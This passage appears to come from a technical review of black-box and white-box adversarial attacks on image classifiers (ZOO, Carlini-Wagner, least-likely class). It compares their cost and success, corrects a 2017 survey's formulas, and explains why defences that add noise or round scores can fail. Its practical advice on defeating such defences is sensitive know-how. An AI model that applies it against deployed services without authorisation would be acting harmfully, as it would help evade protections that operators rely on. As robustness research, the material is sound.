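The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227 and used the remaining iterations to reduce the distortion. The complete run took about 260 minutes. At 256 queries per iteration, it made about 5.1 million queries, including 3.9 million before the first success. The same number of queries would have been enough to estimate the full gradient of Inception v3 only nine times.

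To see which techniques mattered, the researchers repeated the attack with one of them removed each time:

| Version | First success | Final L2 distance | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | Iteration 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No gradual enlargement | None | – | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | Iteration 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No Adam reset | Iteration 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The attack succeeded with gradual enlargement but failed without it. The starting loss was about 120, because the logit for bagel was 12 higher than the logit for piano and c was 10. Without enlargement, the loss was still about half that when the run ended. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of values that the attack then had to search.

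The other two effects are less certain. With importance sampling, the attack first succeeded 2,176 iterations earlier, saving about 560,000 queries, and the Adam reset reduced the final distance by less than 2 percent. These figures come from one run per version on a single image, and the attack picks its values at random, so repeating the runs could change them.

The classifier only just labeled the final image a piano. The bagel's probability fell to about 0.6 percent, and the piano's rose slightly above that, enough to rank first among 1,000 classes. An application that ignored labels with a probability below 10 percent would have rejected the result. An attacker who needs a more confident misclassification has to raise κ.

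The run time also depends on how fast the model answers queries. The local model answered about 330 per second. Against a web service that allowed ten per second, the same run would take almost six days.

A shorter run in the coarse space can be enough for easier cases. In their untargeted ImageNet test, Chen and colleagues kept the noise image at 32 by 32 and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. This run used 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating a single full gradient would take.

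### When the estimates vanish

A failed ZOO run may mean that the model is robust or that the slope estimates were useless, and the two cases can look the same to an observer. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack stopped early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations, and a run with slope estimates of zero would end the same way.

The change of variables from the C and W attack can make the estimated gradients vanish. Chen and colleagues found this on MNIST, where many pixels are pure black or white and the tanh curve is almost flat. They built their code on Carlini's L2 code. With the starting values in that code, changing w by 0.0001 changes a white pixel by about 0.00000000005. That is roughly a thousand times smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so both queries contain the same image and the estimate is zero.

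For MNIST, Chen et al. dropped the change of variables and clipped each pixel to the valid range after every update. They kept the change of variables for CIFAR-10, where most pixels lie away from the limits of that range and the attack converged faster with it.

Rounded scores produce the same symptom. According to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), the online service BigML reported probabilities to five decimal places, while Amazon's gave 16 significant digits. On the two-pixel classifier, rounding changes the estimate of (8, 0) as follows:

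| Decimal places | Estimated gradient with h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 5 | (7.95, 0.16) |
| 4 | (6.4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) |

With two decimals, all four queries return 0.74 for A and 0.10 for C, which hides the change. Occasionally, a probability falls on different sides of a rounding threshold in the two queries. If C's probability rounded to 0.09 in one query and 0.10 in the other, the estimated slope would be more than 500. Slope estimates that are mostly zero, with a few very large values, are therefore a strong sign of rounding.

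A larger h helps. With h = 0.05, scores rounded to two decimals give an estimate of (8.4, −0.4), which is accurate enough to attack with. On a deep network, the slope can change over such a distance, so the tester needs an h large enough to change the rounded scores and small enough to keep the estimate accurate.

Ordinary image files cause a similar problem with the input. Their brightness levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, so a change of 0.0001 disappears when the attacker saves the file. An attacker who can only upload such files needs an h of at least one level.

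### When the loss stalls or becomes infinite

If the loss falls and then levels off above zero, the search space is often too small, as in the untargeted attack on the bagel. The remedy is to enlarge it.

If the loss is infinite from the start, the service has returned a probability of zero for the target, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The grand piano's starting probability of 0.000006 would be rounded to 0.00001 at five decimals and to zero at four. Very large logits have the same effect without deliberate rounding. If the two-pixel classifier's logits were 100 times larger, C's logit would be 200 below A's, and C's probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ would be too small for single precision to store. Both queries would then return an infinite loss, and the difference between the two losses would be undefined.

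Liu and colleagues encountered this problem on models trained with defensive distillation, a defence that can push the highest probability very close to 1 and the rest very close to 0. They made the loss finite by adding a tiny constant to every probability. Adding the constant doesn't restore the slope, because the logarithm of a constant is flat. They also added random noise to the image at each iteration, which raised the success rate of their own black-box attack on one such model from about 20 percent to over 85 percent.

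Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, however, report that ZOO itself succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of attacks on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, so distillation doesn't always stop the attack. The outcome may depend on how extreme the model's logits are and how precisely it returns small probabilities.

Library defaults can also make the attack fail on a classifier that is vulnerable to it. By default, Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* runs 20 iterations for each value of c and updates one value per iteration. The original experiments ran at least 1,000 iterations and updated 128 values in each. The library's default step size is 0.01, so 20 updates would move a pixel by about 0.2 at most, which is too little to fool even the two-pixel classifier, whose first pixel has to fall by 0.25.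 The default h is 0.2, or 2,000 times the original value.

### When the service alters its scores

Some defences deliberately make the estimates useless. Khan and colleagues found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of just 0.001 to the returned probabilities could prevent the attack without affecting the model's accuracy. Averaging up to 100 answers per query did not restore ZOO's success rate.

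The two-pixel classifier shows why so little noise is enough. With noise of 0.001 on each probability, the estimated slope for the first pixel has a standard error of about 72, while the true slope is 8. Averaging 100 pairs of queries reduces the error to about 7, and reducing it to 0.8 would take about 8,000 pairs. Increasing h takes far fewer queries, since a single pair with h = 0.05 has an error of about 0.14. The adaptive attacks of Khan and colleagues averaged more answers and ran for twice as many iterations, but did not try a larger h, so their results may overstate the protection.

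*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all logits by a random factor before the softmax. The highest logit stays highest, so the label doesn't change. If the first two queries in the example received factors of 1 and 1.1, the penalties would be 2.0008 and about 2.199, and the estimated slope would be about −990 instead of 8. A tester can detect both kinds of randomness by sending the same image several times and comparing the scores.

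That check doesn't reveal the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), because it uses no randomness. The defence adjusts the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one, while keeping the top class the same and limiting the total change to the scores. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help, because they all return the same misleading scores. All three defences leave the model itself unchanged, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't stop adversarial examples that transfer from another model.

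## The 2017 survey's formulas and claims, checked against the original papers

Yuan and colleagues cover the Iterative Least-Likely Class attack, C and W, and ZOO in a catalogue of 15 short entries on attack methods. The entries give a fair idea of how each attack works, but several formulas are wrong. A program that followed them exactly would run a weaker attack, fail outright, or count failed attacks as successes.

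The errors appear in the survey's 2018 revision. Yuan and colleagues published a journal version in September 2019, which may have corrected some of them. In a copy converted to plain text, odd symbols are worth checking against the PDF, because conversion can turn one symbol into another. Conversion is unlikely to explain wrong words or missing terms, which include several of the most serious errors.

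### The least-likely class attack

Yuan and colleagues describe the basic iterative method correctly in words. For the least-likely class version, they give this formula, where y_LL is the least likely class:

x_(n+1) = clip(x_n − ε·sign(∇J(x_n, y_LL)))

The formula has the correct minus sign but the wrong step size. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale, while this formula changes it by the whole budget, ε, in every step.

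At ε = 16, the first pass would move almost every value to the edge of its allowed range, as the one-step attack does. That attack left an Inception v3 with 29.5 percent accuracy, compared with 0.7 percent for the iterative attack. Later passes can improve on the first, but only coarsely, because a value that isn't close to 0 or 255 can take only 3 levels (its original level and the two edges of its range) instead of 33. If the target's loss is lowest when a value rises by about 6 levels, steps of 1 will reach that point and hover around it, while steps of 16 will alternate between no change and a change of 16.

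A test on a simple model can miss this error. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.3, the correct attack and the survey's version both end at (0.2, 0.2), because the signs of the gradient never change.

In the text accompanying the formula, Yuan and colleagues mistakenly write that the attack tries to "maximize the cross-entropy loss" for the least likely class, which would make that class even less likely. Changing the formula's minus sign to a plus to match the text would move the two-pixel image to (0.8, 0.8) and raise the probability of the correct class, A, from 0.74 to 0.88.

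The survey's clipping formula uses two symbols for the budget, letting a value rise to x + ξ and fall to x − ε. A reader could reasonably take ξ for the budget and ε for the step size. With a budget of 16 and a step of 1, the attack could then brighten a pixel by up to 16 but darken it by at most 1. On the two-pixel classifier, with a budget of 0.3 and a step of 0.1, the image would stop at (0.4, 0.4) and keep the label A.

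Yuan and colleagues also overstate the results of the print-and-photograph test. They report that the fast gradient sign method is robust to being photographed, while iterative methods "cannot resist phototransformation". But at ε = 16 in the average case, 59.6 percent of the basic iterative method's examples and 27.8 percent of the least-likely class examples still fooled the model after being photographed. The claim is closer to the truth for the least-likely class attack, since photographing alone made the model misclassify some clean pictures. The fast gradient sign method wasn't always robust either, as 61.1 percent of its examples stopped fooling the model at ε = 2.

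Yuan and colleagues' introduction cites two papers, one of them by Kurakin and colleagues, for attacks that confuse autonomous vehicles by altering stop signs. Kurakin and colleagues reported no experiment with vehicles or traffic signs. Apart from the print-and-photograph test, they only showed a few printouts, including one of a washing machine, to an image-recognition app on a phone.

### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

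The survey's account of the Carlini and Wagner attack includes the main parts of the method: a distance plus a penalty, a change of variables that keeps pixels valid, a binary search for the constant c, and separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. Yuan and colleagues write that the penalty g satisfies g(x′) ≥ 0 if and only if the classifier returns the target class. Carlini and Wagner's condition uses ≤ 0 instead.

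This matters when a program decides whether an attack has worked. At κ = 0, the penalty is never negative, so every image passes the survey's test, including the unchanged original. The program would report a 100 percent success rate and zero distortion for any model. With a positive κ, it would also reject images on which the target class has a clear lead.

Yuan and colleagues then describe Z, which stands for the logits, as "the Softmax function". Replacing the logits with probabilities turns the penalty into f2, which is much less reliable. Changing the method of keeping pixels valid doesn't solve the problem. In Carlini and Wagner's average-case attacks on MNIST, f2 succeeded 63 percent of the time with clipping inside the objective and 74 percent with projection, but the mean distortions were 8.99 and 15.06, about two and four times those of the logit penalty.

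The mistake also makes κ unusable for making adversarial examples that transfer to other models. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no image could reach the margins of up to 40 that Carlini and Wagner used in their transfer tests.

Yuan and colleagues also wrongly credit Carlini and Wagner with changing the saliency map attack, JSMA, to use probabilities instead of logits. Papernot and colleagues had made that change when they tested defensive distillation, as Carlini and Wagner confirmed with them.

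The survey's formula for the L2 attack has the most visible consequences:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1)‖ + c·g(½·tanh(w) + 1)

The expression inside the first pair of bars is the new image. The formula should subtract the original image, x, before measuring the length. Without this subtraction, it measures how far the new image is from black, so the attack searches for the darkest image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

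The table shows how this error and the reversed success test would affect an attack on the two-pixel classifier that starts from (0.5, 0.5) with target C and κ = 0. Each row assumes the rest of the attack is correct.

| Version | Image returned | L2 distance from the original | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attack | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | A and C tie |
| Reversed success test | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | A |
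| Original image left out of the distance | (0, 0) | 0.71 | C |

The black image in the last row receives the label C, so a tester who checked only the label would accept it. The survey's formula would give it a distortion of zero, although it is almost three times as far from the original as it needs to be.

The same thing can happen on a real network. Carlini and Wagner found that their MNIST classifier labelled an all-black image a 1. With 1 as the target, the best solution to the survey's formula would therefore be a black image, whichever digit the attack started from. For the other targets, the formula would reproduce an experiment in which Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to a black image that produced each label. None of the resulting images was recognisable as a digit.

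The second half of the formula has a misplaced bracket. The expression ½·tanh(w) + 1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so every pixel the classifier receives would be 0.5 brighter than in the image whose length the first half measures. With both errors, the search on the two-pixel classifier would still end at black, but the classifier would receive (0.5, 0.5) and return A, so the attack would fail for every value of c. The original paper's formula lacks a closing bracket at this point, which may have caused the mistake.

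The survey's formula also leaves out the square on the distance. This error is less serious because the closest image stays the same, although the attack needs a different c. On the two-pixel classifier, with x restored, c would have to exceed 1/8 instead of 1/16. However, an unsquared distance has no gradient when the perturbation is zero, where the attack starts, and some software returns an invalid number there.

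A careful reader can fix most of this using the survey itself. Just before the formula, Yuan and colleagues correctly define the perturbation as ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x.

According to the 2017 survey, the L0 attack determines each pixel's importance from the gradient of the L2 distance, not the gradient of the penalty. The gradient of the squared L2 distance is twice the change, so the survey's rule amounts to freezing the pixel that has changed least, the simpler rule that Carlini and Wagner rejected. This happens to be close to what Carlini's code usually does.

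The survey's L∞ formula, which fails to penalise darkened pixels, is a faithful copy of the one in the original paper.

### Zeroth Order Optimization

Yuan and colleagues give this formula for ZOO's slope estimate:

slope ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / (2h)

The survey's formula matches the original symbol for symbol, but f has a different meaning. Chen and colleagues use f for the loss and F for the classifier. In the survey, f is the classifier, and the list of symbols defines its output as a single label.

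Taken literally, the formula subtracts one label from another. If the labels A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, both queries around (0.5, 0.5) return 1, so the slope is zero. At the boundary between A and C, the queries return 1 and 3, so with h = 0.0001 the slope is −10,000. An attack that started from the original image would never move, because the slope there is zero.

A reader might instead take f to mean the probabilities, as in the survey's own formula for ZOO's penalty. Each pixel value would then have a separate slope for every class, or 1,000 slopes on ImageNet, with no rule for combining them. Using only the target's probability would give a very small slope. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and the grand piano's probability started at 0.000006. Its slope would therefore be about 170,000 times smaller than the slope of its logarithm,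 and the distance term would easily outweigh it.

The survey also copied the penalty formula without converting it to the survey's own notation. Chen and colleagues use x for the changed image, but the survey uses x for the original and x′ for the changed image. The survey's penalty for x′ therefore depends only on x and stays the same however much the attack changes the image. Most programmers would notice that the loss never changed.

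Yuan and colleagues warn that ZOO's queries take a lot of computation, and they mention that it updates randomly chosen values with a version of Adam. They leave out the coarse noise image, its gradual enlargement and importance sampling. A version of ZOO built from the survey would have to search all 268,203 values from the start when attacking Inception v3, and the attack on the bagel picture failed without gradual enlargement. The survey also gives the curvature formula without mentioning Newton's method, the only part of ZOO that uses the formula. Its conclusion that ZOO performs comparably to Carlini and Wagner's attack holds for small images but not for ImageNet.

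### The taxonomy table

The survey's taxonomy table classifies whole papers, not individual attacks. The C and W entry agrees with the original paper, but the other two have gaps:

| Paper | Survey's entry | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Least-Likely Class | Untargeted, no limit on change | Untargeted and targeted attacks, fixed L∞ budget |
| C and W | Targeted, smallest L0, L2 or L∞ change | The same |
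| ZOO | Targeted and untargeted, tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | The same, and also tested on MNIST |

"Untargeted" is correct for the basic iterative method, which comes from the same paper, but not for the least-likely class attack. The table lists several other papers as both targeted and untargeted, and could have done the same here. Yuan and colleagues classify the attack as targeted in a second table, on its use against models that label every pixel of an image.

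The survey's table lists the least-likely class attack under "none" for its limit on the perturbation, which conflicts with the survey's own definition. The survey counts an attack as "constraint" if it only requires the perturbation to be small enough, and the least-likely class attack meets that definition because it clips the perturbation to a budget. The table also lists the fast gradient sign method under "none" but a later version with momentum under "constraint". A tester searching the table for targeted attacks, or for attacks with a fixed budget, would miss the least-likely class attack in both cases.

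Leaving out ZOO's MNIST test hides a practical warning, since that was where Chen and colleagues saw their gradient estimates vanish.

### How far the survey is still useful

The survey is still a reasonable summary of the field in late 2017. Yuan and colleagues considered only papers published before November of that year, so it predates most of the attacks that testers now use. Its categories for an attacker's knowledge, target and limit on changes to the input still work well for describing a new attack. The survey also warns that researchers tested their attacks on different datasets and models, so their results are hard to compare.

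The 2017 survey is a poor basis for writing code. Carlini and Wagner published their program, as did Chen and colleagues. The least-likely class attack takes only a few lines once the programmer has the step size and number of steps from the original paper.

Anyone with results from code based on the survey can start by reclassifying every returned image and measuring its distance from the original. These checks would expose the reversed success test and the black images. They would not expose the oversized step or the use of probabilities in place of logits, because those errors weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

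## How the three attacks compare in success, distortion and cost

The published success rates for the three attacks on Inception v3 look easy to rank. Kurakin and colleagues report that the model misclassified more than 99 percent of images after the Iterative Least-Likely Class attack. Carlini and Wagner report 100 percent for their attacks, and Chen and colleagues 88.9 percent for untargeted ZOO. But each group counted success differently:

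- For the least-likely class attack, any wrong label counts, and no pixel value may move by more than the budget.
- For C and W, a targeted attack has to produce the chosen label, "no matter how much change was required".
- For ZOO, any wrong label counts and the change has no fixed limit, but the attack has to finish within 1,500 iterations.

When an attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, its success rate means little unless the distortion is also reported. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

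The choice of distance can also decide which attack looks better. Suppose a tester lowers the budget of the least-likely class attack on the two-pixel classifier until the attack only just works. It then ends at (0.25, 0.25), while C and W ends at (0.25, 0.5). The attacks tie on L∞ distance, at 0.25 each, but C and W has the smaller L2 distance, at 0.25 compared with 0.35.

ZOO can also be the best choice for an attacker who has access only to the model's output probabilities, even if both white-box attacks would find smaller changes. The most useful comparisons are therefore between two attacks on the same model, using the same distance measure.

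### C and W against repeated sign steps

Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with a method they call iterative gradient sign, which uses the same update as the least-likely class attack but accepts any target. They searched over ε for each image and kept the smallest value that worked, with the step size fixed at 1/256. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses a search over ε, for the basic iterative method. The search turns a fixed-budget attack into a smallest-change attack, so the attack's mean distance can be compared with that of Carlini and Wagner's.

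The table gives mean L∞ distances for successful attacks only, on a 0 to 1 scale. The success rate is 100 percent unless the cell gives another figure.

| Images and target | C and W L∞ | Repeated sign steps | One sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest class | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random class | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, hardest class | 0.23 | 0.26 | None (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
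| CIFAR-10, random class | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, "untargeted" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random class | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ImageNet, "least likely" | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | None (0%) |

On the small images, C and W performs about as well as repeated sign steps. It finds changes 7 to 17 percent smaller in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the easiest CIFAR-10 class, sign steps find changes 15 percent smaller. That result contradicts the paper's abstract, which calls the new attacks "never worse" than earlier ones. Later in the paper, Carlini and Wagner call their L∞ attack "comparable in quality to prior work", which fits the small-image results better. Wiyatno and colleagues nevertheless write in their review that all three C and W attacks consistently outperformed the earlier ones.

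On CIFAR-10, the mean change made by C and W was 18 percent larger than that made by sign steps. The way C and W lowers its threshold may explain part of this difference, but it should add at most about 11 percent to the change.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. For the "least likely" target, C and W succeeded every time with a mean change of 0.01, while sign steps failed on 2 percent of images and averaged 0.03 on the rest. These means are rounded to one significant digit, so the true ratio could be from about 1.7 to 3.7. The fixed step of 1/256 may have worsened the sign-step results, because it is large compared with C and W's changes. Carlini and Wagner did not report results for a finer step.

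The heading of that column may also be misleading. According to the text, Carlini and Wagner approximated the hardest ImageNet target by trying 100 random classes and taking the hardest of them. A sample of that size would include the model's least likely class for only about one image in ten. The least likely class also isn't necessarily the hardest to reach, as we saw with the two-pixel classifier. The column is good evidence about difficult targets in general, but it may not describe the least-likely class attack exactly.

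Another claim about ImageNet is too broad. Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes a value by one level, or about 0.004, but their mean distortions for chosen targets are 0.006 and 0.01, or about 1.5 and 2.6 levels. One level must therefore have been too little for many combinations of image and target.

The extra precision makes Carlini and Wagner's attack about ten times slower than repeated sign steps, by their estimate. This figure is rough, and they decline to give exact times, because they had optimised some programs more than others. For example, they made the L2 program 10 to 100 times faster by running hundreds of attacks at once, but did not do the same for the L∞ attack. No attack in their tests took more than a few minutes per image.

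### The larger gains under L2

C and W has a clearer advantage under L2. Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats. The mean L2 distances were:

| Images | C and W L2 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

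DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as large as C and W's on MNIST, 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as large on ImageNet. The C and W paper claims an improvement of 2 to 10 times for L0 and L2, so the MNIST result falls short of that. The C and W figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from running nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and keeping the result closest to the original.

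Carlini and Wagner give no L2 distances for repeated sign steps, but the L∞ results set an upper limit. If all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input moved by 0.03, the L2 distance would be about 15.5, seven times the mean of 2.22 for the C and W L2 attack with the "least likely" target. The real distance would be lower if some values moved less.

### ZOO against C and W on small images

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the C and W L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner. They ran untargeted attacks on 200 random images. For targeted attacks, they aimed each of 100 images at all nine wrong classes, making 900 attacks. Both methods tried up to nine values of the constant c.

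They also tested attacks through a substitute model. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean L2 distance and the mean time per attack:

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and W, white-box | 100%, 1.48, 0.48 min | 100%, 2.01, 0.53 min | 100%, 0.18, 0.20 min | 100%, 0.38, 0.16 min |
| ZOO with Adam | 100%, 1.50, 1.38 min | 98.9%, 1.99, 1.62 min | 100%, 0.20, 3.43 min | 96.8%, 0.40, 3.95 min |
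| ZOO with Newton's method | 100%, 1.52, 2.75 min | 98.9%, 2.06, 2.06 min | 100%, 0.24, 4.41 min | 97.0%, 0.54, 4.40 min |
| C and W on a substitute | 33.3%, 3.61, 0.76 min | 26.7%, 5.27, 0.80 min | 25.3%, 2.97, 0.47 min | 5.3%, 5.74, 0.49 min |
| Fast gradient sign on a substitute | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

The fast gradient sign attacks took 0.005 seconds or less each, and training the substitute took another 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 minutes for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues left out the attacks' L2 distances because the method works with an L∞ budget.

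ZOO with Adam almost matches the white-box C and W attack in success and distortion. Its mean distance ranges from 1 percent below C and W's to 11 percent above. The mean is lower only for targeted attacks on MNIST, where it excludes roughly ten failed attacks that were probably hard, so it doesn't show that ZOO found better solutions.

Two groups running the same attack also got results that differed by at least this much. When Chen and colleagues ran C and W on MNIST, they got mean distortions of 1.48 and 2.01, compared with 1.36 (easiest class) and 1.76 (random class) in the original paper. They used different images, all nine targets instead of one random target, and 1,000 iterations for each value of c instead of 10,000.

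The methods differ much more in running time. ZOO with Adam took about 3 times as long as C and W on MNIST, and 17 to 25 times as long on CIFAR-10. These ratios understate the time ZOO would need against a remote service, because a local graphics processor can evaluate many small images together. With nine values of c, 256 queries per iteration and no early stopping, one attack could use up to 2.3 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 million on MNIST.

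### The weakness of the substitute models

ZOO succeeded far more often than the substitute attacks, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, ZOO with Adam reached the chosen class in 96.8 percent of attacks, compared with 5.3 percent for the Carlini and Wagner attack on a substitute model. Because of this difference, ZOO also took less time per success, about 4 minutes compared with 9 for the substitute attack, even without counting the time to train the substitute.

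The fast gradient sign method did better than C and W on the substitute in three of the four tests, but with a budget of 0.4, or 102 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Changes this large can fool a network even when the attacker knows nothing about it. When Bhagoji and colleagues added random noise at a smaller budget of 0.3, four MNIST networks misclassified between 4 and 39 percent of the images. The 76.1 percent in the table therefore isn't comparable with ZOO's success rates, which came from much smaller changes.

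Chen and colleagues helped the substitute by giving it the same architecture as the target, but they trained it from only 150 images and five rounds of new ones. Better substitutes can succeed much more often. In Carlini and Wagner's transfer test, where both MNIST networks had far more training data, nearly all examples transferred at κ = 20, while Chen and colleagues' untargeted substitute attack succeeded a third of the time at the same κ.

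The architecture also makes a large difference. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on two other networks they had not queried. With iterative sign steps and a chosen target class, up to 80.3 percent of the examples worked on a second ResNet, but at most 5.9 percent worked on a simpler network. The low success rates in the table apply to one way of building a substitute, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do with plenty of training data and a good guess at the target's design.

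Substitutes also need far fewer queries than ZOO. Doubling 150 images five times gives 4,800, so about 4,800 labels were enough to train a substitute that could be reused for every later attack. A single ZOO attack can use hundreds of times as many queries. An attacker who can make only a few queries and doesn't need a particular wrong class could reasonably prefer the substitute, despite its lower success rate.

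### Whether ZOO is comparable on ImageNet

Yuan and colleagues conclude in their survey that ZOO "achieved the comparable performance" to C and W. The claim comes from Chen and colleagues, who make it in their conclusion without limiting it to small images. Their ImageNet results don't support it:

| Untargeted attack on Inception v3 | Success rate | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| C and W | 100% | 0.37 |
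| ZOO with Adam | 88.9% | 1.20 |

On 150 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, ZOO failed about one time in nine, and its changes were 3.2 times as large as those of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The margin of error on ZOO's success rate is about five percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two attacks' success rates.

Chen and colleagues limited ZOO to short runs with the coarse noise image, and they expect more iterations to improve both figures. The bagel case shows that a finer noise image can also help, though it takes much more computation. ZOO may come close to C and W on ImageNet with enough queries, but the published results don't show this.

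The difference in distortion has little effect on how the images look. An L2 distance of 1.20, spread over a whole Inception v3 input, typically changes each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level, and Chen and colleagues describe the results as visually indistinguishable from the originals. The difference matters much more for measuring robustness. A tester who relied on ZOO alone would estimate the average distance to an adversarial example at more than three times the C and W figure, and would count a ninth of the images as safe.

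The survey's claim therefore holds for success and distortion on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for neither on ImageNet. It doesn't hold for cost on any of the three datasets. Yuan and colleagues themselves call ImageNet the best dataset for evaluating attacks, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are easy to attack and defend.

The ZOO paper's only targeted result on ImageNet is for an image of a bagel, with a final L2 distance of 3.43. C and W averaged 0.96 for random targets in its own paper. Little can be concluded from comparing these figures, because the first comes from a single difficult image and the second from 1,000 ordinary ones.

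### Sign steps with estimated gradients

ZOO differs from the least-likely class attack in its access to the model and its method of search. To separate the effects of these differences, a tester can keep the least-likely class attack's sign steps but replace the true gradient with an estimate. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in December 2017, using random targets instead of the least likely class. They estimated every entry of the gradient from pairs of queries, as ZOO does for selected entries.

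On one MNIST network, with a distortion budget of 0.3, 40 steps took 62,720 queries and 3.5 seconds per image. The untargeted attack always succeeded, and the targeted version succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a distortion budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps took 61,440 queries and about 30 seconds, and both versions always succeeded. Estimating one slope for each group of pixels cut the MNIST attack to about 8,000 queries but lowered untargeted success to 98.4 percent.

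These attacks need far fewer queries than the limits set for ZOO on small images, partly because they only have to keep the change within a set size, while ZOO keeps searching for a smaller L2 change. The untargeted MNIST attack had a mean L2 distance of 2.1, compared with 1.50 for ZOO on a different network.

The advantage wouldn't carry over to ImageNet without a way to reduce the number of queries. An attack on Inception v3 that estimated the full gradient at each of the usual 20 steps would take 10.7 million queries, about 28 times as many as ZOO used in its untargeted ImageNet test.

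Bhagoji and colleagues also say that ZOO takes up to 160 times as long as their method, but the efficiency section they refer to contains no timing for ZOO. Dividing ZOO's published 1.38 minutes on MNIST by the 0.5 seconds of one of their faster attacks gives about 166, so they may have compared times from different computers and networks. The query counts are better evidence than this ratio.

Their experiments also compare the cross-entropy loss of the least-likely class attack with the logit loss of C and W inside the same loop. For targeted attacks, both losses succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on all seven networks. Neither was consistently more successful, but the logit loss produced L2 distances 19 to 49 percent smaller. The choice of loss mattered far more for untargeted attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy loss for the true class succeeded 46 percent of the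 time and the logit loss 100 percent. The researchers needed a much larger h to estimate the cross-entropy gradient, so poor estimates may explain some of the difference.

### Choosing an attack, and the comparisons still missing

The costs in this table are for one image:

| Attack | Access | Target | Distance | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Least-Likely Class | Weights and gradients | The least likely class | Fixed L∞ budget | 20 gradient computations at ε = 16 | A quick check at a set budget |
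| C and W | Weights and gradients | Any chosen class, or any wrong class | Smallest L0, L2 or L∞ change | Up to 90,000 gradient computations in the L2 code | Estimating the smallest change, especially under L2 |
| ZOO | Output probabilities | Any chosen class, or any wrong class | Smallest L2 change | 384,000 queries in the untargeted ImageNet test, 5.1 million for the bagel | Small images, or a model that allows very many queries |

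None of the three original papers ran all three attacks on one model. Kurakin and colleagues published before the other two attacks existed, and Chen and colleagues did not run the least-likely class attack. The papers also did not compare the attacks using equal computation, for example by giving sign steps as many gradient computations as the Carlini and Wagner attack. Kurakin and colleagues photographed only examples made with sign steps, so the papers do not compare how well the three attacks survive a camera.

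Later testing platforms allow broader comparisons. DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* offers 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and *CANARY* includes at least 15 white-box and 15 black-box attacks. But running many attacks on one model ranks them fairly only if each is implemented correctly. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the DeepSec study used faulty implementations that made the attacks look much weaker than they are. A tester comparing the three attacks should first check that each program reproduces a result from the attack's original paper, then record the L2 and L∞ distances of every returned image and the number of gradient computations or queries.

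## Using the attacks to test a defence

Developers of defences have often mistaken a failed attack for a robust model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 researchers had shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The most common cause of these false claims of robustness is gradient masking, in which a model gives attacks useless gradients although adversarial examples still exist.

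### Defensive distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. Papernot and colleagues adapted it into a defence in 2015, using two networks of the same size and a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature T:

probability of class k = exp(Z_k/T) / (exp(Z_1/T) + exp(Z_2/T) + … + exp(Z_m/T))

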